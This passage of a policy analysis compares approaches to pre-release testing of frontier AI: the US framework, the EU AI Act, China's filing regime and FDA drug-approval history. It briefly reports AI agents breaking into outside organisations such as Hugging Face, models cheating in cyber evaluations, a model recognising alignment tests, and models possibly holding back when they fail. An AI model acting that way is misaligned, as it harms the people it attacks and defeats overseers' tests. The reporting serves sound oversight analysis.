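*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House went through its framework for carrying out the executive order with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, and that the companies agreed to it. The text is secret, so the public knows about it only from officials' brief remarks and from people who attended or heard about the meeting.

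These people told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed (the developer keeps its weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

This is narrower than the cyber threshold in the order, which made no exception for open models, but "national security risks" also covers much more than hacking. The tests still seem to be about hacking. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as cybersecurity assessments of what a model could do in an attack.

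A general-purpose model that is good at biology is usually good at software too, so it would probably cross a threshold based only on hacking. But a specialised model trained on genetic data might help someone make a pathogen without being able to hack anything. The 2023 order had a separate, lower compute threshold for such models, and the 2026 order has no equivalent.

During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing a nearly finished model gives more reliable results than testing an early one, but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

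In September, industry sources told Axios that they still didn't know how to define a covered model. One of them summarised the government's definition as "you know what I mean". That may work for five companies whose staff talk to officials every week, but a newcomer couldn't use it to tell whether its model is covered. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered among the unknowns.

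### Four cases that strain the definitions

The table applies the definitions to four kinds of model.

| Case | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Classified cyber threshold | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model as capable as a covered one | Only if training used enough compute | Only if the developer is also large | Covered | Excluded |
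| Modified version of a tested model | Depends on whether the original training counts | Same, and the modifier must be large | Covered if still capable enough | Unclear |
| Model used only inside its developer | Covered | Covered if the developer is large | Covered | Covered only if the developer submits it |
| Foreign model | Covered on paper | Covered on paper if the developer is large | Covered, but the developer need not cooperate | Outside its practical reach |

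Open-weight models are the most serious omission from the August framework. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen et al., 2023) showed that this cost less than $200 for one of Meta's best models at the time. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for open models than for closed ones.

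The administration has reasons for the exemption. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models did not yet match the best American systems. If they trail by four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute found for hacking, defenders have had that long to repair their software. Reviewing American open models might also send users to Chinese ones. But if an American developer released the weights of a model that led the field, these reasons would no longer hold, and the definition would still exclude the model. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told industry they might extend the framework to open models later.

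The difficulty with modified models is catching important changes without reviewing every change. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold exempts the thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but it also exempts anyone who removes the safeguards for $200. For the original developer, a better trigger for a new review would be a marked rise in the model's test scores or a change in its safeguards. Testers could have measured the underlying capability of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 once, but they had to test Fable's safeguards separately because the two models' safeguards differed.

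For models that a developer uses only internally, the point at which the duty to test begins matters more than how the law defines a covered model. A threshold of 10^26 training operations covers a model whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses it, but a duty that begins at release would miss the internal use before it. The executive order lets a company approach the government during development but does not require it to. Reviewing every internal experiment would be excessive, since laboratories train many versions that they soon discard. A law could instead require testing once staff use a model for ordinary work or let it act with little supervision.

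Foreign developers have little reason to join an American voluntary scheme. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want the government's goodwill, and that "China doesn't care about that." The administration has considered other tools, such as restricting American dealings with Chinese laboratories or letting American companies host Chinese models only if they accept liability for security breaches. These would limit use by law-abiding Americans but would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights. The government can, however, test a foreign open model without the developer's permission as soon as it is released, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Such testing comes too late to prevent the release, but defenders can learn from it what to expect.

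### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more dangers than any American law. It applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, which gives them a commercial reason to comply. It also covers open-weight models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations unless the developer shows otherwise. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The European Commission says they must also notify it once they know they are developing such a model, so the first duty arises before release.

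These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that models already on the EU market before August 2025 have a longer transition. The office now has four main powers:

- It can require documents and information, under Article 91.
- It can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer must then give access to the model, and even its source code, or face a fine.
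- It can tell a developer to correct a problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under Article 93.
- It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 101. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

Even so, the Act lets a developer release a model once it has done its own evaluation and paperwork, without waiting for the Commission to reply. To take the model off the market, officials have to investigate and show why. Official delay therefore leaves a possibly dangerous model on sale, whereas in an approval regime it would hurt the developer. Delay is a real risk for an office with limited staff. By Agence Europe's count, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect.

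The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. No evaluation or restriction under the new powers is publicly known yet.

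A dispute over the Act's reach followed in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, reports that the AI Office judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

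The text offers some support for both sides. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which seems to cover laboratory experiments. But Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. The Commission's reading seems better for a model that is already on sale in Europe, and for one whose agents attack a real company, since that is hardly just a test any more. The exclusion is a serious obstacle to that reading when a model stays inside the developer's laboratory.

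### China's filing procedure

China has a review before release, and it is mainly about content. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to that public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. In practice this includes almost any public chatbot. The procedure has four main steps:

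1. The provider tests its own service. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The provider draws at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.
2. It sends its provincial internet regulator the results, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
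3. Provincial officials check the documents, put questions to the model, and pass the case to the CAC in Beijing.
4. The CAC makes its own review. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds a product on a model that has already completed the full procedure usually needs only a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full procedure, 238 of them that year, and the total passed 600 during 2025. The CAC counts services, many of them for a single industry, so the number of frontier models is far smaller.

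The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorist propaganda, pornography and false information. The 31 risks in the standard also include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The list does not include a model's ability to write attack code or help build a weapon, the main dangers that American and British tests cover.

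For public services, "filing" is an approval regime, although the word suggests that the provider only has to notify the government. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing models' answers in detail, and that one company failed its first attempt without getting a clear reason and needed months to pass.

### Does a safety mandate become control of content?

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, uses China as a warning to Washington in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). Loesel argues that a government whose approval a developer needs before it can earn revenue can demand concessions. The first might be safeguards against cyberattacks, but a later administration would inherit the same power and might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. This could happen without anyone intending it at the start,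 because each new condition adds only a little to the previous ones.

China supports only half of this argument. According to Loesel, registration began as a light post-launch requirement, and regulators increased their power by withholding approval, which turned it into a licence. But the subject did not drift from safety to content, because the 2023 measures included the rule about socialist values from the beginning. A one-party state that already censored newspapers and websites extended its censorship to chatbots, which is weak evidence about whether an American office that tests for hacking would end up judging opinions.

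The American evidence is more relevant. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It restricted federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that guidance issued in December required agencies to determine whether models comply, and that companies' federal contracts could be at risk.

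The order covers purchasing and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A buyer may reasonably want neutral answers, but officials who decide what counts as neutral are judging content, and a developer is unlikely to train separate models for the government and everyone else. The government needed no approval regime for any of this, which weakens Loesel's claim that the danger comes from review before release. The order also shows that an administration wants to influence models' answers, and a veto over release would let it do that much more effectively.

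CAISI has already assessed political content. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek measured hacking skills and resistance to jailbreaks, and also found that the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. That finding may well help an American company choose a model, and nothing happened to DeepSeek as a result. But the same unit now has the staff and methods to test for both danger and opinion. If a statute gave it power over releases without saying which tests count, the drift that Loesel fears could happen without a new institution.

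### Three barriers against drift

A statute could list the dangers that testers may consider and forbid them to act on anything else. The list would work only if its terms were hard to interpret broadly. "Ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help" has little to do with politics, but "national security risks", the reported wording of the August framework, could include a model's account of a war. Europe's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. These may be real dangers, but they are poor grounds for a veto because testers have to judge them largely by what a model says.

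A closed list of dangers can miss new ones. A list written in early 2026 might have included hacking on a user's instructions but left out agents that attack a company on their own, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The legislature could let the agency add dangers to the list, with each addition lapsing after six months unless legislators confirmed it.

Published criteria would let developers prepare and let outsiders notice if officials applied a political test, but publishing every test question would also help developers train their models to pass. Neil Chilson sensibly argues in the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. However, publishing criteria does not stop officials from controlling content if the criteria are themselves about content. China's standard restricts what chatbots may say, and it states its 31 risks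 and pass marks openly. Published criteria therefore also need to be limited to a closed list of dangers.

An expiry date would make legislators reconsider the mandate after they have seen how officials use it. It would also suit a technology that may make today's thresholds useless within a few years. But governments often find ways to keep expiring powers. When the previous American export control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept its rules in force for most of the next 17 years by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. An AI statute would have to bar officials from continuing its powers under another law. Even then, Congress might renew the statute every few years with little debate.

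All three barriers limit the grounds on which officials may act, but limiting the measures they may take would probably constrain them more. An official who can delay a model for at most 30 days has much less bargaining power than one who can hold it back indefinitely, whatever grounds the statute allows.

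## Burden of proof and evidence: the experience of drug approval

A 30-day cap limits how long officials can hold a model, but it does not settle whether the developer may release the model if officials are still testing it on day 31. Congress has tried both answers in drug law. The rule that Kevin Hassett invoked when he compared AI models to drugs dates only from 1962, when Congress adopted it for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after two weaker rules.

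### Three drug laws

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled products, but it let companies sell new drugs without prior approval. Officials could act only after a product went on sale, by seizing it or prosecuting the seller. The penalties could be trivial. In 1916, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, government chemists found that a well-known snake oil liniment was mostly mineral oil, and its seller paid a $20 fine.

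In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in a toxic relative of antifreeze and sold the mixture untested. Over 100 people died, many of them children. The company had stated the ingredients accurately. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, its only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol. A bill to replace the 1906 act had been stuck in Congress for five years, and the deaths led Congress to pass it.

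The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless officials objected or extended the period, to a maximum of 180 days. A drug could therefore reach pharmacies without any official approving it, so FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's official history, overstates the requirement by calling it "pre-market approval". A lawyer addressing the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973 more accurately described applications that officials "permitted to become effective".

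The 60-day rule nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Its American distributor applied to the FDA in September 1960, before anyone had linked the drug to the defects. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, and the company gave up in March 1962. A busier reviewer could have let the deadline pass, and the drug would have gone on sale lawfully. Even without approval, the company had given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, which the 1938 act barely regulated.

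Congress reversed the default in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, so that nobody may sell a new drug "unless an approval of an application" is in effect. The government has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, and if it does neither, the drug stays off the market. Companies also have to prove that a drug works. According to the FDA's *Part III*, Congress told the agency to apply this test to every drug introduced since 1938. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

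### When the deadline passes

The default determines who is harmed when the agency is slow. If companies can sell a product unless the agency objects in time, a short-staffed agency lets dangerous products through. Requiring approval first means that delays hold up good products along with bad ones, and officials have less reason to hurry because the delay hurts the applicant. A company whose 180 days have run out can sue, but a court will normally order the agency to decide, and the agency may then refuse.

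Tests of AI models can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the model being tested. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a British law had required AISI's approval for releases, the pause could have kept every new frontier model off the market for weeks. Under the 1938 rule, the same models would have been released without those tests.

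Kelsey's tactic also shows that whoever decides when an application is complete controls the deadline. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA first takes up to 60 days to decide whether it can accept an application for review. The 180-day review cycle ends in an approval or a "complete response letter", which explains why the agency won't approve the application as it stands. An AI statute with a 30-day limit would have to specify what a developer must submit to start the 30 days. Otherwise officials could postpone the deadline indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more documents.

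A law can also use different defaults at different stages. Drug companies may begin human trials 30 days after notifying the FDA unless it objects, but they need its approval to sell the drug. Similarly, a developer could be allowed to give a model to a few partners if officials didn't object, but need approval before general release. It would make sense for the default to depend on how easily a mistake can be undone. If officials miss a deadline, letting a closed model go ahead is tolerable because its developer can still withdraw it. The 1962 rule requiring approval is more attractive for a very dangerous open model, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

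### How the FDA gets its evidence

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then runs Phase 1 trials to look for toxic effects, usually in a small group of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 and 3 trials test safety and effectiveness in patients, and the larger ones compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company applies for approval after completing these trials.

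In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. They argue that each part strengthens the other: a company runs more and better trials because it cannot sell the drug without them, and it behaves well because it will need the agency's approval for its next drug too. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts these incentives with fines on technology companies, which often amount to "a budget line".

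The record of follow-up studies supports this argument. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company does further studies. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. AI developers might likewise leave safety work unfinished if they were allowed to release a model before completing it.

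The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA traditionally asked for two successful trials, each with at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring a useless drug, so such a drug had at most a 1 in 1,600 chance (0.025 × 0.025) of passing both. Since 1997, one trial with supporting evidence has sometimes been enough. The agency now also offers guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works, as Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains.

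The company bears the burden of proof. Officials must refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe" or if they have too little information to tell. Congress balanced this by giving companies a hearing and an appeal to a federal court. Even when an approved drug is an imminent hazard, only the head of the department may suspend the approval at once, and the company then gets an expedited hearing. In his June letter to Anthropic, Howard Lutnick did not offer a hearing or an appeal.

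The FDA consults advisory committees of outside experts on difficult decisions. The committees usually meet in public and vote, but their votes don't bind the agency. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA went against 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, mostly by being stricter.

Since 1992 companies have also paid for much of the reviewing through user fees, and in return the FDA promises to meet target dates. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Reviews became much faster, but the deadlines may have harmed safety. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, a serious safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety announcement, and these problems were more common among drugs approved close to the deadline. Officials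 may have rushed, but drugs with worrying data also take longer to review and so are more likely to reach the deadline.

### The cost of each kind of error

A regulator can approve a bad drug or keep a good one from patients. The painkiller Vioxx is an example of the first error. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that by then it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The victims of the second error are much harder to find, because nobody knows which patients a delayed drug would have saved. Officials therefore expect more blame for a bad approval than for a long delay.

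The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the second error in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law and about 16 a year afterwards. His statistical model predicted that the number would have stayed roughly the same without the law. He also thought the law saved patients little money, since doctors had already been learning to avoid useless drugs. He concluded that its net effect on consumers was like a 5 to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

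Critics disputed both halves of this calculation. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged how Peltzman measured the waste on ineffective drugs, and the FDA's later finding that almost a third of the older products did not work suggests that doctors had been slow to learn which drugs were effective. The fall in new drugs also had other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, where regulation was lighter. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, American regulation roughly halved the productivity of research, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

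Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked how much evidence the agency should demand to minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting useful ones. An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), details the calculation, measuring harm per patient on a scale where death is 1. It sets the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07, an estimate of the harm from the side effects of medical treatment. The harm of rejecting a useful drug is that of the disease itself, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

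Suppose a drug for pancreatic cancer works with probability p. Approving it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 0.07, and rejecting it has an expected loss of p × 0.71. Approval is better if p is above 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), which is about 9%. For prostate cancer, the same calculation gives 58%. The full model also determines the size of the trial, because a larger trial gives better evidence but makes everyone wait longer for a drug that works.

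| Disease | Harm per patient | Best false-positive rate | Best trial size, per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5% false-positive threshold is about right for some major diseases, far too strict for the deadliest and too lax for milder ones. The 2019 version gives optimal thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

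These figures depend heavily on an assumption that half of all drugs entering the final trials work. If only ten in a hundred did, a false-positive rate of 27.9% would let through about 25 useless drugs along with the ten good ones. A lax standard might itself lower the share of drugs that work, by encouraging companies to submit weaker candidates. But the main lesson still holds, for AI as well as for drugs. No single standard of proof is right for every product, because the right one depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

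### Aducanumab and independence under pressure

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It must then run another trial to confirm that patients do better. Most AI tests also use surrogates. For example, a score on a simulated network stands in for damage to a real one.

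Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab showed how accelerated approval can weaken a regulator's independence. The company stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. Further data then suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial, while the other still showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the better trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three members resigned. It had switched to accelerated approval on the ground that aducanumab removed amyloid plaques from the brain, a basis for approval it had not asked the committee to consider.

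A congressional investigation later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. They had also written the advisory committee's briefing document together. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

The FDA's scientific bet was plausible. In 2023 lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, won full approval after slowing decline by 27% in a large trial. The problem was that officials changed the test after seeing the results, while working closely with the company that would profit. The FDA's clear statute, expert staff and public hearings did not prevent this, but they allowed outsiders to discover it. An AI tester that depends on developers for access and keeps its criteria secret could change its test in the same way without anyone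 finding out.

### Reputation and politics

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (later Ezell's co-author) argues that the FDA's authority came from its reputation as well as from statutes. Companies, doctors and judges deferred to the agency because they thought it competent and vigilant. Its reviewers were already asking for evidence of effectiveness in the 1950s, before the law clearly required it, and Kelsey's fame in the summer of 1962 helped persuade Congress to give them more power. On this account, Congress was partly ratifying authority the agency had already earned.

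This is encouraging for AISI and CAISI, which could earn deference through good work before any legislature gives them a mandate. But an agency that relies on its reputation has reason to fear the errors that people notice, and so to delay too much. Its reputation can also decline quickly when politicians interfere.

The administration cut thousands of FDA jobs in 2025, and the agency still had more than 1,000 open positions in November 2026, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. In June 2025 the FDA began offering vouchers for very fast reviews to companies whose products served national priorities, which came to include lower prices. Newsday's opinion article *FDA turmoil* (2026) charges that the administration has tied some approvals to political considerations. The vouchers lend this charge some support, since a drug's price is unrelated to its safety or effectiveness,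 though a faster review is not necessarily a favourable one.

In August 2026 Trump chose a White House aide, Heidi Overton, to lead the FDA (WTOP News, *Trump picks Dr. Heidi Overton, a top White House aide*, 2026). The White House withdrew the nomination in November on the eve of a key Senate vote (Lupkin, *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA*, 2026). Analysts did not expect this to disrupt the agency's work (Gardner, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, 2026). The 1962 law fixes what a company must prove, but politics can still influence the choice of who judges the proof. Even so, the law leaves a president less discretion than a secret threshold does, and the head of the FDA, unlike the head of CAISI, needs the Senate's consent.

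### A product without a stated use

The FDA asks whether a drug is safe and effective for the uses on its label. Its reviewers know who will take the drug, what benefit to measure, and where to look for harm, starting with the liver. A general-purpose model has no such label. The same model may correct an essay, diagnose a rash and search a company's network for weaknesses, and its users will find other uses that nobody tested.

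Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval regulation, "simplistically applied", is a poor fit for frontier AI. Regulators would struggle to decide when a modified model counts as a new product, or to estimate the probability of harms that have never happened. Imagined scenarios are an imperfect substitute. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell say their conclusion describes present conditions and does not prove that an approval system is impossible. They also note that the huge computing needs of frontier models make development easier to detect.

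A reviewer can avoid some of the difficulty by starting from a specific danger instead of a use. For example, a reviewer can test whether a model can take over a company network without help, but not whether it is safe in general. If the model passes, the public still learns nothing about other dangers. Drug approval has a milder version of this problem, because doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA has never reviewed.

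The requirement to prove effectiveness does not carry over from drugs to AI models, since hardly anyone wants officials to decide whether a chatbot is useful. Drug reviewers can therefore weigh benefits against side effects, but an AI reviewer who tests only for dangers will see only reasons to delay a model's release.

### What a hacking test can show

AISI's latest cyber test, Zero Energy, is about as good as current evidence gets. It is a simulated company network that the institute built with stronger security than its earlier ones and without deliberately planting a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network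 on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

The result has three limits. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, nobody was defending the network, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that protect the public version. The test therefore shows what the model can do for someone who has got past its safeguards and gained a foothold in an undefended network, not how often an ordinary customer could break into a well-guarded bank. AISI could correct the set-up error and rerun the test within days, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years.

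Tests like this can prove danger much more easily than safety. If a model succeeds in all 12 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 78% under the same conditions. If it fails all 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, which matters because a criminal can keep trying. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to show that the rate was below 1%. They could afford that at a few hundred dollars a run, but the result would cover only one network and one way of prompting the model. Fable 5's safeguards underwent thousands of hours of attacks before its release, yet a dispute over a jailbreak arose within days.

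A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In a drug trial, patients' expectations can distort the results, so researchers don't tell them whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Testers cannot easily hide a test from a model that can recognise one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These evaluations examine what a model chooses to do, so good behaviour in them is now weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The problem is smaller for hacking tests. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test, though a model that fails might have held back.

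Testers also have to check a model's successes, by reading how it reached the goal before counting the run. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in its *Updates on AISI's work*. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, argue that better tools for measuring safety are urgently needed. They are right, but a government has to decide about this year's models with the tools it has now.

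### When is a delay worth it?

The reasoning that Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat applied to drugs also gives a rule for holding a model. Officials should hold a release if

probability of harm × size of the harm × share of it that the delay averts > cost of the delay.

Suppose a release could lead to attacks costing $200 billion, a month's delay would let defenders prevent half of that damage, and the delay would cost developers and users $300 million. The delay is then justified only if the probability of the attacks is above 0.3%. At a probability of 0.1%, it prevents an expected $100 million of harm, and at 1%, it prevents $1 billion.

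Officials might initially estimate a 0.1% chance that a model would cause a disaster. If a test result is ten times as likely to come from a model that would cause one as from a model that wouldn't, it raises the estimate to about 1%. That is enough to justify holding the model without proof that disaster is likely, though the evidence is far weaker than what a drug company needs for approval.

The share of harm that a delay averts matters just as much. If anyone could download a comparable model from abroad, a month's delay might avert only 5% of the harm, and the break-even probability would rise to 3%. Longer delays are also harder to justify. Suppose the risk is 1% and a second month averts another 5% of the harm because defenders have already fixed the worst flaws. The extra month prevents $100 million of expected harm and costs $300 million, so officials should hold the model for one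 month and then allow its release.

Nobody knows whether the probability is 0.1% or 1%. AISI's test gives an excellent estimate of whether a model can break into Zero Energy, but hardly any information about how many criminals will try something similar or how much damage they will do. Two honest experts could disagree by a factor of ten, which in this example is enough to change the decision. When the evidence can't settle the question, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If officials have to prove that the model is too dangerous, the developer can release it, but if the developer has to prove that the model is safe enough, the release has to wait.

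### Proposals modelled on drug approval

Stein and Dunlop's *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to pass approval gates at several points between development and use. Industry fees would help pay for the regulator. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two gates for only the largest AI projects, one before a large training run and one before deployment. The gate before training would address the dangers of internal use, which a release test misses. But there is no model to examine at that stage, so officials could judge only the developer's plans and security. The proposal also sensibly lists several steps governments should take before they apply approval regulation to frontier models at all.

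In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) sets out the Cato Institute's view that an FDA-style system for AI would be a mistake but still better than the White House's informal process. The last two years at the FDA strengthen Londoño's worry that officials would punish companies that politicians dislike, but they also support the preference for a formal system. Critics can object to a priority voucher because the agency announced the programme, but they cannot examine an AI framework that nobody has published.

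Tests are weak at proving safety, which is a good reason not to copy the 1962 burden of proof whole. If a developer had to show that its model was safe for every use, it could never succeed, and officials could refuse any model they chose. Dividing the burden would be fairer. The government would first have to show that a model had a specific dangerous ability, using a test whose criteria it had already published. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards kept that ability from people who would misuse it.

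In November 2024 AISI published a template to help developers argue that a model lacked offensive cyber abilities. The developer of the models that solved Zero Energy can no longer make that argument for them and has to rely on safeguards instead. Tests can find holes in those safeguards but can't prove that none remain. A law would therefore have to set how much testing is enough, for example a fixed number of hours by skilled attackers whom the developer did not choose.

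## Who does the testing: delegation, independence and the experience of aviation certification

If the developer is not allowed to choose the attackers who test its safeguards, someone else has to find them, and CAISI has few such people on staff. Governments usually solve this kind of problem by delegating. A legislature may tell an agency to decide which products are safe enough to sell, and the agency may then delegate some of the work to private parties, such as a testing company or even the manufacturer's own engineers. American courts limit each step separately, and aviation regulators have decades of experience with both steps.

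### What American courts allow

The Constitution gives only Congress the power to make laws. Congress may still leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning that it sets out the policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied this test to a programme that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay whatever is "sufficient" to fund the programme. In early 2022, this was 25.2% of their projected interstate revenue. The statute set no maximum, but six justices upheld it. They reasoned that the word "sufficient" bars the FCC from collecting more than the programme needs, and that the statute describes the programme in enough detail to make this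 a real limit.

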